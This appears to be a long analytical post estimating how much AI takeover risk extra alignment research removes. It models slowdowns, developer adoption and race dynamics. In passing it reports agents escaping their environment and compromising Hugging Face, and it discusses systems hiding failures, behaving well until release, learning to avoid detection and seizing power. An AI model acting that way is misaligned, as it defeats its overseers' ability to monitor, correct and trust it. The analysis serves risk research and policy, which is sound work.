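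MIRI also argues that researchers' understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities. Engineers shape a modern system's goals only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A tiger trained not to attack its keeper hasn't come to share the keeper's wish to live, and it may still attack when hungry enough. MIRI thinks closing the gap could easily take several generations of researchers. It doubts that a well-funded crash programme would work, because few experts can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one, and the people making proposals have strong incentives to oversell them. If MIRI is right, even a very large increase in alignment research would fail, at least in the next few years.

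The last step in the argument is that companies will not wait for the research. A cautious company can halt, but that doesn't stop a reckless one. Even clear evidence of danger might not persuade governments to stop everyone, since economies are likely to depend more and more on AI, making a halt more expensive. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it can be built without killing everyone. It proposes starting with an "off switch", in which governments would track the relevant chips and confine advanced AI work to a few monitored sites so that they could shut it down if they decided to.

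### Which steps critics dispute

Lawfare's review of the book called its central thesis unproven, because the risk depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

The period before superhuman AI matters most for the claim about testing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that experience with AI so far doesn't look like this. It also points out that the book discusses accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never the successes. A reply in the discussion of *A non-review* argued that gradual progress doesn't help, because at some point people go from failures they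 can learn from to failures that kill them, and what they learned before that point still has to hold after it.

The reply is right that people can't learn from a failure that kills them, but how much capability jumps between systems also matters. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last one that people tested safely, the methods that worked on the earlier system are more likely to work on the new one. A misaligned system of moderate ability might also attempt something and fail in public. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Everyone survived, and people could study what had gone wrong. The first step is therefore weaker than it sounds as long as progress is gradual. It gets stronger if AI systems start improving one another within months, because the jumps in capability then get larger.

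Some researchers reject the claim about understanding because they think present methods are good enough. Transformer reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Like other good news about present methods, this lowers the estimate of today's risk but is weak evidence about s. Others dispute the claim because they hope to automate alignment research and expect AI to do generations of work in much less time. MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI for this.

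Someone can also think each step of the argument is likely and still have some hope. Suppose they give each of the three steps an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. There is then a 51% chance that all three are true. If research without a slowdown has a 0.1% chance of success when all three hold, and a 20% chance when at least one fails, its overall chance is 9.8%. To get that below 1%, this person would need to be more than 95% sure of the whole argument. The steps are probably correlated, which would change the 51%, but an overall chance as low as 0.1% would still require near certainty that all three hold.

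### What a slowdown would add

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not intervened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, told Axios that delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

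Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. After that, a company moving at full speed might have only months to align much stronger systems. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about the proposal, Kokotajlo gives several reasons why three months would not be enough. Developers can't fix the worst failures one by one if a capable system hides them. They may have to halt several times and restart training with a different design. Making a system safe may also require longer training.

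Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade would be enough to solve alignment, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. It might be enough if the early years produced a billion trustworthy AI researchers that think a hundred times as fast as people. The plan would therefore let AI reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and pause there. The pause could continue indefinitely if alignment were still unsolved. Even if the plan goes ahead, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

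MIRI researchers would stop earlier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. People could keep using current, safe applications. Which of the two plans is better depends on whether AI at the level of human experts can be trusted to do alignment work. If it can, stopping before anyone builds it would make the remaining work much slower. If it would already be too dangerous to trust, pausing at that level would be too late.

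Ryan Greenblatt's October 2025 estimates of the risk of an AI takeover show how much politics might matter. Across five levels of political will, the estimates range from 75% with almost no will to act to 7% with a ten-year international effort, which is 91% lower.

Time accounts for only part of that, because governments that agree to a ten-year delay would also pay for far more safety work. Suppose that without a slowdown a company has three months between automating its research and building superintelligence, and spends 7% of its effort on alignment. A slowdown gives it two years and raises the share to 70%. The company then has 8 times as long and puts 10 times as much effort into alignment each month, so its total alignment effort grows 80-fold. If progress grows with the logarithm of effort, the longer period accounts for 47% of the added progress (ln 8 / ln 80) and the larger share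 of effort for the other 53%.

This calculation treats a month of work by ten people as equal to ten months of work by one. That overstates the value of adding staff, because no one can learn from a training run before it ends. Still, attributing all 68 points to either delay or additional research would overstate what it could achieve without the other.

The extra effort in a slowdown also leaves less for additional researchers to contribute, just as a large amount of research by AI would.

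A survey could ask researchers for the chance of solving alignment with one, three or ten years of lead time, holding the amount of research fixed. Nobody seems to have published such a survey, so for now people have to estimate these chances themselves.

### Combining worlds with and without a slowdown

The solution chance is an average over worlds that slow down and worlds that don't:

s = k × s1 + (1 − k) × s0

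- k is the chance of a slowdown long enough to matter.
- s1 is the solution chance with such a slowdown.
- s0 is the solution chance without one.

Someone who finds MIRI's argument almost entirely convincing might set s0 at 0.1%. If they also think a serious slowdown has a 10% chance of happening, and that extra research would then succeed half of the time, their solution chance is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.001, or about 5%. That is low, but about fifty times the 0.1% they would get by ignoring the possibility of a slowdown. So believing that research is hopeless without a slowdown doesn't imply that the addressable share is near zero.

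The table changes one input at a time.

| | k | s1 | s0 | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 50% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Slowdown less likely | 5% | 50% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Slowdown more likely | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Slowdown too short for most of the work | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Some hope without a slowdown | 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |

The fourth row is probably closest to MIRI's view if the slowdown lasts only a decade, because an institute that expects alignment to take generations shouldn't give ten more years of research a 50% chance of success. One way to account for longer slowdowns is to split k by length. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a ten-year slowdown, in which extra research succeeds 20% of the time, and a 2% chance of a slowdown that lasts for generations, in which extra research succeeds 80% of the time. Each contributes 1.6 percentage points, and s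 is about 3.3%.

Because s covers only worlds where alignment would otherwise fail, k has to be the chance of a slowdown in those worlds. This is lower than the overall chance of a slowdown, because a long delay might let the present field succeed without help. Suppose 10 out of 100 worlds slow down, and the present field solves alignment in 4 of those 10 and in none of the other 90. Of the 96 worlds where it fails, only 6 have a slowdown, so k is 6.25% rather than 10%, and s falls from 5.1% to 3.2%.

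In the starting example, about 98% of the solution chance comes from worlds with a slowdown. Someone with these beliefs who wants to do alignment research should favour work that would produce results over a decade, such as a better theory of how training shapes goals. A quick fix for next year's models would add almost nothing, unless it also made a slowdown more likely. Alignment research and work towards a slowdown would also make each other more valuable. Doubling the chance of a slowdown, k, from 10% to 20% almost doubles the chance of a solution, s.

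### Evidence on the chance of a slowdown

The AI Futures Project advocates its plan but gives it, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. With the other inputs from the starting example, that puts s between 2.6% and 10.1%. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement didn't yet exist.

Opinion inside AI companies has moved since 2023. *Governance of superintelligence*, published that year by OpenAI's then chief executive, president and chief scientist (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever), argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult. It would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a slowdown plan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,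 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman, still OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki have since called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring in the title is a new system that watches the riskiest work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and that staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

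OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 for safety and security work. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't need to slow down, but in early September Fortune reported that it had paused some training too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It later delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*.

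These pauses are weak evidence for a large k. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, less than 1% of the decade in Greenblatt's safest case, although the hold on its largest run was a separate measure. A company that pauses to repair its security knows roughly what it has to fix and when it will be done, but alignment work has no such end date. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were slowing or pausing some work but that neither was stopping. The pauses count against a strict reading of MIRI's third step, because a leading developer accepted a delay while its rivals carried on. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would accept a two-year delay.

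On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed something closer to a slowdown. They want the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to raise the limits as safety measures improve and human abilities grow. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before building a more powerful system. The first threshold would concern whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold.

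The proposal fits the formula because it would make progress wait until safety work is ready, however long that takes. It would also apply to a perfectly aligned system, which Altman and Brockman think could still slip beyond human control. But it has no force until other developers agree. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether rival labs follow comparable standards. This is MIRI's third step from a company's point of view. Developers have to wait together because a company that waits alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage.

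Suppose someone started with k at 10% and thinks that pauses and proposals like these are twice as likely in worlds heading for a serious slowdown as in other worlds. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, so k becomes 18%, and s in the starting example rises from 5.1% to 9.2%. The factor of two is a guess. It would be closer to one for someone who thinks companies say such things mainly to look responsible, and higher for someone who believes their complaints about competition, since an agreement would then serve the companies' interests.

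### When delay helps less careful developers

A slowdown that binds only careful developers can make things worse. If the leading company stops for a year and a rival with weaker safety practices overtakes it, the rival builds the first dangerous system. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

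The force of this objection depends on the chance of solving alignment without a slowdown. Suppose the chance is 50% if everyone observes a slowdown, and 10% if the slowdown collapses and a careless developer takes the lead. Someone who puts the chance at 25% without a slowdown should support attempting one only if it is more than 37.5% likely to hold. Someone who puts it at 0.1% has almost nothing to lose, because a failed slowdown can't lower the chance by more than a tenth of a percentage point. So the objection gives an optimist good reason to oppose a fragile agreement, but it gives Yudkowsky and Soares little reason to do so.

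An agreement that covers every important developer would avoid the problem if countries could verify it. The AI Futures Project claims that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in data centres large enough for countries to declare. It estimates that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, and expects that a secret project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress and would slow as well. If he is right, even a slowdown in the United States alone would give away less of its lead than it seems to, although rivals would presumably come to rely less on American progress during a long delay.

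If an agreement to freeze AI capabilities breaks down after factories have kept producing more and better chips, the race resumes with far more computing power than before. One commenter on *AI 2040* warned that this could make a freeze harmful overall. To keep the build-up reversible, the plan would let each side disable the other's new data centres, either through kill switches or by having them built in third countries, where destroying them is less likely to start a war. But a government about to break the deal would have a strong reason to protect its data centres first.

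Some people who oppose a pause add that safety research learns mostly from building and using new systems, so stopping development would also stop much of the learning. This objection is stronger against a complete halt than against a cap that lets people keep using and studying AI at a fixed level of ability. Someone who accepts it should lower s1 more for a halt than for a cap, and should be wary of any estimate of s1 that doesn't specify what researchers would be allowed to build.

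## Judging whether developers will use what research finds

A solution that arrives in time still removes no risk until developers apply it. The use chance, u, is the chance that every developer who matters applies the solution, in worlds where it arrived in time only because of the extra research. People who see governance and deployment decisions as the main obstacle think this chance is low, so they expect even excellent research to leave most of the risk in place.

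On a common account, safety requires a technical solution, developers who hold back a system when they aren't sure it is safe, and enough coordination that competition doesn't push them into releasing it anyway. Success in one of these can make up for weakness in another. If the solution comes a year after the first company could release a dangerous system, that company and its rivals must all wait a year for it. If the solution has no drawbacks and obviously works, even careless companies in a fierce race would probably adopt it. In the formula for the addressable share, s covers the technical solution and u covers the other two.

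The parts also affect one another. A reliable test for misalignment would make cautious decisions much easier. A false rumour that a rival is about to release can make them harder, because a careful company may then release its own system first, believing it to be the safer of the two.

### What a safe system costs

For a developer, the alignment tax (also called the safety tax) might mean spending months on tests, keeping people involved in decisions that AI could make alone, or settling for a weaker model.

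Companies have commercial reasons to use some alignment research. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that nobody would buy a cleaning robot that kills the cat, and that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. But these incentives cover only harms that also hurt the company. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch separates the alignment problems that industry will solve for its own reasons from those it won't. The second group includes the side effects of competition among many developers and AI systems, which Critch considers the most likely source of existential risk.

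David Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a company can pay for an aligned system and be sure of getting one. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he argues that much of the work is in finding out whether a system is safe. People may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do, while an AI system could decide in milliseconds. If so, keeping people involved will mean giving up more speed as AI gets faster, even if alignment methods improve.

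Krueger also imagines a company that can make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That chance is one microdoom, or about 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, so the company makes about $125,000 per expected death. Its owner's own risk of dying rises by only one in a million, which many people would accept for far less money. If a thousand companies take the same risk, the total chance of everyone being killed is about 0.1%.

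The number of developers matters because one developer's refusal to apply a solution can be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If six developers are each 90% likely to apply a solution, independently, the chance that all six do is only 53%. For that chance to reach 90%, each developer would have to be about 98% likely to apply it.

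Developers also have to keep applying a solution. Carlsmith expects more and more groups to become able to build dangerous systems once the first group can. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone skips the solution, the chance that nobody skips it for ten years is about 60%.

Some developers could refuse to use alignment research without causing a catastrophe, because people might notice a misaligned system and shut it down, perhaps with help from aligned ones. If people could reliably contain whatever a particular developer released, that developer wouldn't count among those who matter, and u would be higher. Better cybersecurity and better monitoring of AI systems could therefore raise u without persuading anyone to be careful. A high alignment tax also makes containment harder, because the people defending against misaligned systems have weaker AI.

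### Why a company would release a misaligned system

Carlsmith's report breaks the risk from power-seeking AI into six claims about the period up to 2070, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

- People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works (65%).
- They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
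- It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to release (40%).
- Some of the released systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the separate claims gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised this overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 but did not publish new probabilities for the claims.

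The incentive to release misaligned systems affects both Carlsmith's 40% for difficulty and his 65% for damage. The 40% is mostly a judgment about the alignment tax, the extra cost of building an aligned system rather than a misaligned one. The claim would still be true if a method aligned AI at ten times the cost, and cheaper methods would make it less likely. Caution and regulation mainly affect the 65%. Carlsmith doesn't put it higher partly because people may have already seen smaller failures and responded to them, and because there are strong incentives to avoid such expensive mistakes. Halving either figure halves the total, so on this account a donor could fund research to make alignment cheaper or work to make releases more cautious, depending on which figure is easier to reduce.

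Carlsmith worries about companies releasing AI systems that perform well in every test. Systems that obviously misbehave wouldn't be useful, so Carlsmith doesn't expect companies to release them. Carlsmith compares the systems that test well to engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will work for food and entertainment. At first scientists keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory. Then a pandemic starts, and the chimpanzees could design a vaccine. They could also win elections and wars for whoever employs them. People who refuse to use them start losing to people who do, even if everyone knows the chimpanzees would seize power given the right opportunity.

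A company could also make an honest mistake about whether its system is safe, and the system might encourage the mistake by behaving well until its release. Krueger expects the temptation to release a dangerous system to be greatest when alignment is partly successful. Nobody wants a system that ignores instructions, and a fully trustworthy one would be safe to release, but a partly aligned system is useful enough to sell and still dangerous, so research that achieves only partial alignment could raise the risk.

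Companies that are behind may be the most tempted to develop unsafely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave people a choice between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option. The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, so the result is only loose evidence about how a company would treat a risk to everyone. But it suggests that anyone estimating u should look more closely at the developers in third or fourth place than at the leader.

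A race to the bottom is not inevitable. Drug companies also gain a lot from being first, but Carlsmith suggests that regulation, legal liability and market pressure have kept their standards high enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise lists liability, coordination and demand for reliable systems among the factors that can stop competition from reducing safety. The comparison with medicine is less reassuring for AI that could cause extinction, because legal liability depends on people surviving to bring claims.

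### Whether safety research can backfire

A low u means that good research goes to waste. Some critics make the stronger claim that the research could do harm. Critch argues that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. When researchers find better methods for making AI follow instructions, companies quickly use them to release products sooner and to build better tools for their own programmers. An obedient coding assistant will also help someone build an unsafe system. Critch doesn't conclude that people should stop doing this research, and thinks that AI arriving sooner could even be safer in some situations. Critch advises researchers to work out how particular companies and governments will use a result before they produce it.

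Research may still help on average even if some of its uses are harmful, and researchers can choose topics with those harms in mind. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends reporting how much a method improves general capabilities alongside how much it improves safety, and avoiding methods that improve both. Avoiding them would exclude some useful work, since methods that make AI more reliable often make it more capable.

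Safety research could also change how much risk companies choose to take. People who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model, built by Robert Trager and others, in which companies trade safety against performance. Suppose a breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance. A company that had accepted a 10% risk to stay competitive can now build a stronger system at the same risk. Its rivals do the same, and competition can cancel the entire reduction in risk.

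An important exception in the model is companies that are already building the most capable systems they can. They have no more performance to gain by taking risks, so a safety improvement makes them safer. This implies, oddly, that small improvements help most when companies care least about safety. In the model, a safety improvement can even raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice.

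*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's model of a single AI company to three that race each other, and finds a smaller effect. Each company initially uses half of its computing power for research on stronger models, and the chance of catastrophe is again 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the companies raise the share for stronger models to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tested, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

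Gan chose the inputs so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, but someone who finds the model plausible could still multiply the benefit of partial progress on alignment by about 0.7. The correction wouldn't apply to a complete solution, because going faster adds no risk if no speed is dangerous.

It is inconsistent to believe both that companies ignore the danger of AI and that making it safer will embolden them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe hurts every player equally, whoever causes it. The risk then cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. If companies behave this way, neither evidence of danger nor a safety breakthrough will change when they deploy. They would still have to accept the alignment tax of using the breakthrough,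 so research that lowers that tax would be especially valuable.

The most radical objection comes from Cappelen and Hawthorne, two of the philosophers who described the four survival stories, writing with Josh Dever. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, the climber asks for chalk. The chalk will help the climber get higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it turns a few broken bones into a death. The argument about AI has the same structure:

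- A serious safety failure will happen at some point. (The paper suggests counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The premises imply that people shouldn't do safety work, and the philosophers present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They reply to several objections, arguing in one reply that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction because only safety needs precise control. They also argue that fallible people have to write and enforce any safety measure, which limits how reliable it can be.

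The argument's weakest premise is that failure is certain. If an early failure has a 10% chance of ending in extinction and a later one has a 30% chance, research that only postpones the failure triples the risk. But research that has more than a two-thirds chance of preventing the failure for good lowers the risk overall. People who think alignment is close to impossible should therefore take the argument seriously, at least for methods that only keep AI well behaved a little longer, while those who expect a lasting solution can mostly ignore it.

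The third premise is also doubtful. A climber without chalk stays low, but AI companies might keep advancing without good alignment methods. One reader of Cappelen and colleagues remarked that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising ones. Another objected that the paper had overlooked a pause, which the reader called the main safety measure people are arguing for. A pause is more like persuading the climber to come down than providing chalk.

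### What companies have done so far

Nobody has a full solution to offer companies yet, so evidence on u has to come from how companies treat existing safety measures. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to roll back its commitment to pause is probably the best-known example. It suggests that even a company that talks a great deal about safety won't reliably make a large sacrifice alone. But a pause without a solution could last for years, while a solution might reduce performance by a few percent. A company could easily refuse the pause and accept the solution, so the decision is better evidence about solutions that require large sacrifices than about those that require small ones.

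OpenAI has accepted a moderate computing cost, which The Next Web put at 20%, for its new safety monitoring. If a full solution cost about as much, there would be reason for optimism that OpenAI, at least, would use it. However, OpenAI introduced the monitoring after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a developer that has had no such incident may be less willing to accept the cost.

Companies also release systems with known flaws. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the public although the model did worse than its predecessor on some of the company's own alignment tests. Those flaws are nowhere near catastrophic, and a company that refused to release anything imperfect would release nothing. But a company used to weighing mild warnings against commercial benefits may treat a serious warning the same way, particularly if it can't tell the two apart.

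An estimate of u should also include the chance that a developer adopts a solution but makes a mistake in applying it. The configuration error behind Anthropic's hacking incidents shows that willingness alone doesn't prevent such mistakes.

The broadest commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to have:

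- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
- a team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- oversight of the whole process by an independent committee of its board

The signatories also plan regular meetings to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish the audit results. Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later.

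The accord raises u mainly by making it easier to detect when a company skips a known solution. An auditor could notice the omission, and a shared standard would make it harder to defend. But nobody could force the company to change course, and all six signatories are American. If a Chinese developer also matters, it would not be enough for all six to use every known solution.

Voluntary restraint on speed has a limited effect in Gan's model. When one of the three companies almost stops its research on stronger models, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. The accord doesn't limit speed, so it wouldn't change the race in the model. Audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. In the model, raising safety work's share of computing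 power from 5% to 25% at every company lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the companies race faster.

The number of competitors matters in these models too. With two companies instead of three, the risk in Gan's model is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also finds that when the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Above a certain number of companies, each one keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

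A government could try to solve the problem by subsidising careful developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models this and finds that giving cheaper computing power to a company that cares much more about safety than its rivals often helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can make the outcome worse. With a rule that binds every company, the government doesn't have to judge which developer deserves a subsidy.

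### Whether research and evidence can raise u

However, u isn't fixed, and research can raise it. After someone has found a first, expensive solution, further research can lower the alignment tax, just as engineers make most technologies cheaper over time. Research can also produce tests that regulators could require. Anyone who assumes that researchers can't affect developers' behaviour will therefore underestimate how much risk the research can address.

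Evidence of danger might change policy as well. OpenAI, for example, paused after the Hugging Face break-in, a failure that hurt nobody. Carlsmith expects such warnings to help but gives three reasons not to rely on them. Recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and training away the visible behaviour may only teach a system to avoid detection. More capable systems will give fewer warnings, because they can better predict what people will catch. Some developers may go ahead anyway, because they think the risk is lower or care more about the reward. Krueger compares AI to climate change, where some forty years of scientific consensus have not been enough.

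The comparison with climate change is only partly fair. The harm from carbon emissions is spread over decades and falls mostly on people other than the emitters, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the executives who caused it. But AI researchers, unlike climate scientists, don't agree about the basic danger.

### Putting a number on u

Multiplying the chances for individual developers gives too low an answer if they tend to act alike. A cheap solution would appeal to all of them, and a law could bind all of them. It is easier to estimate three chances:

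- c is the chance that the solution is cheap enough for every developer who matters to adopt it out of self-interest.
- g is the chance that, if it isn't, enforceable rules make all of them adopt it.
- v is the chance that, without such rules, all of them pay for it voluntarily.

Then

u = c + (1 − c) × (g + (1 − g) × v)

If c is 30%, g is 20% and v is 10%, the use chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 50%, the same as in the invented example that introduced the formula for f. If six developers decide independently, a v of 10% means each is about 68% likely to pay, so the assumption isn't very cynical.

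The table shows how much each part matters. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | c | g | v | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Middle case, but research makes the solution cheaper | 60% | 20% | 10% | 71% |
| Governance is the main obstacle | 10% | 10% | 2% | 21% |
| The same, but with a good chance of binding rules | 10% | 60% | 2% | 65% |
| The same, but research makes the solution cheaper | 50% | 10% | 2% | 56% |

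Someone who thinks governance is the main obstacle would probably choose numbers like those in the third row. Research would then achieve about a fifth of what it could if everyone used the results. Binding rules would triple the value of research, which is a strong argument for working on them. But reducing the performance lost by using the solution, which is a technical problem, would help nearly as much. Someone with this view therefore has much more reason to support some kinds of alignment research than others. For example, a method that reduces performance by 2% could be worth more than a slightly more reliable one that reduces it by 50%.

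Voluntary restraint has surprisingly little effect on u. Raising v from 2% to 20% in the third row increases u only from 21% to 35%, even though each of the six developers would have to go from about 52% to 76% likely to voluntarily use the research. This is a reason not to change u very much each time a developer makes or breaks a pledge.

Binding rules are also more likely if there is a slowdown, because governments that can verify and enforce a limit on AI development could probably also require developers to use an alignment solution. Someone who thinks research can succeed only during an international slowdown should therefore estimate u for worlds that have one. If g is 80% in those worlds and the other inputs stay at their middle values, u is 87%. Using the ordinary 50% would double-count the difficulty of getting governments to cooperate, because the low chance of a slowdown has already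 reduced s.

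## Calculating the result under each view

The rest of the calculation is arithmetic once m, s and u are chosen. The calculations below use a total risk (p) of 25%, a current field (N) of 350 people and an enlarged field (N\*) of 100,000. With these values, p × f / (N × ln(N\*/N)) becomes 0.25 × f / (350 × 5.65), so each percentage point of the addressable share (f) corresponds to about 1.26 microdooms per added career.

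The view that research is hopeless without a slowdown has two rows in the table, because the result depends on whether a slowdown is possible. All the inputs are illustrations, not figures that supporters of these views have published.

| | m | s | u | f | Microdooms per added career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough effort solves alignment | 80% | 80% | 90% | 58% | 73 |
| Governance is the main obstacle | 40% | 80% | 20% | 6.4% | 8 |
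| Hopeless without a slowdown, 10% chance of one | 95% | 5.1% | 90% | 4.4% | 5.5 |
| Hopeless without a slowdown, no chance of one | 95% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 0.11 |

In the first row, the optimist expects the enlarged field to remove 58% of a 25% risk, or 14.4 percentage points. Dividing that by 350 × 5.65 gives a risk reduction of 73 millionths from the next person to join.

The optimist's figure is nearly 700 times the lowest one, but only about 13 times the pessimist's if a slowdown has a 10% chance. The two pessimists in the table agree about how hard alignment is, how much of the risk comes from it and what research can achieve without a slowdown, so the 51-fold difference between their results comes entirely from their disagreement about politics. Even a 1% chance of a slowdown would raise the lowest figure from 0.11 to 0.65.

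A zero chance of a slowdown is also hard to defend, because the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for one in September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Calling for a slowdown is much easier for a company than slowing down, but it doesn't take much evidence to raise the estimate from zero to 1%.

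The optimist and the person who blames governance assume the same solution chance, so they could agree about every technical question and still get results that differ ninefold. Their estimates differ by a factor of 4.5 on the chance that developers would use the solution, and by a factor of 2 on how much of the risk is misalignment. If binding rules raised the use chance from 20% to 65%, the result in the second row would rise from 8 to 26.

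The pessimists' use chance of 90% is based on the assumption that governments able to enforce a slowdown could also make developers apply a solution. That reasoning doesn't apply to the last row, which has no slowdown. With a use chance of 20%, the last figure would be 0.02 instead of 0.11.

The table also omits a correction for worlds that research saves from misalignment but that something else later destroys. The correction is small for most of these rows but larger for the governance row, where misalignment accounts for 10 of the 25 points of risk and other causes for 15. In that row, 90 of every 100 worlds get past misalignment. If the other causes come later, they destroy 15 of those 90, or 17%, and the figure of 8 falls to 6.7.

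### Changing one input at a time

Giving everyone the same total risk is a little unfair, since people who think research is nearly hopeless, such as MIRI's leaders, usually expect a catastrophe. With a total risk of 95%, the two pessimistic figures rise to about 21 and 0.41 microdooms. The figure for the pessimist who allows for a slowdown is then within a factor of 3.5 of the optimist's, and well above the figure for the person who blames governance. But the higher total risk offsets only part of the difference, because it can't rise more than fourfold from 25%, while the share in the last row is almost 700 times smaller than the optimist's.

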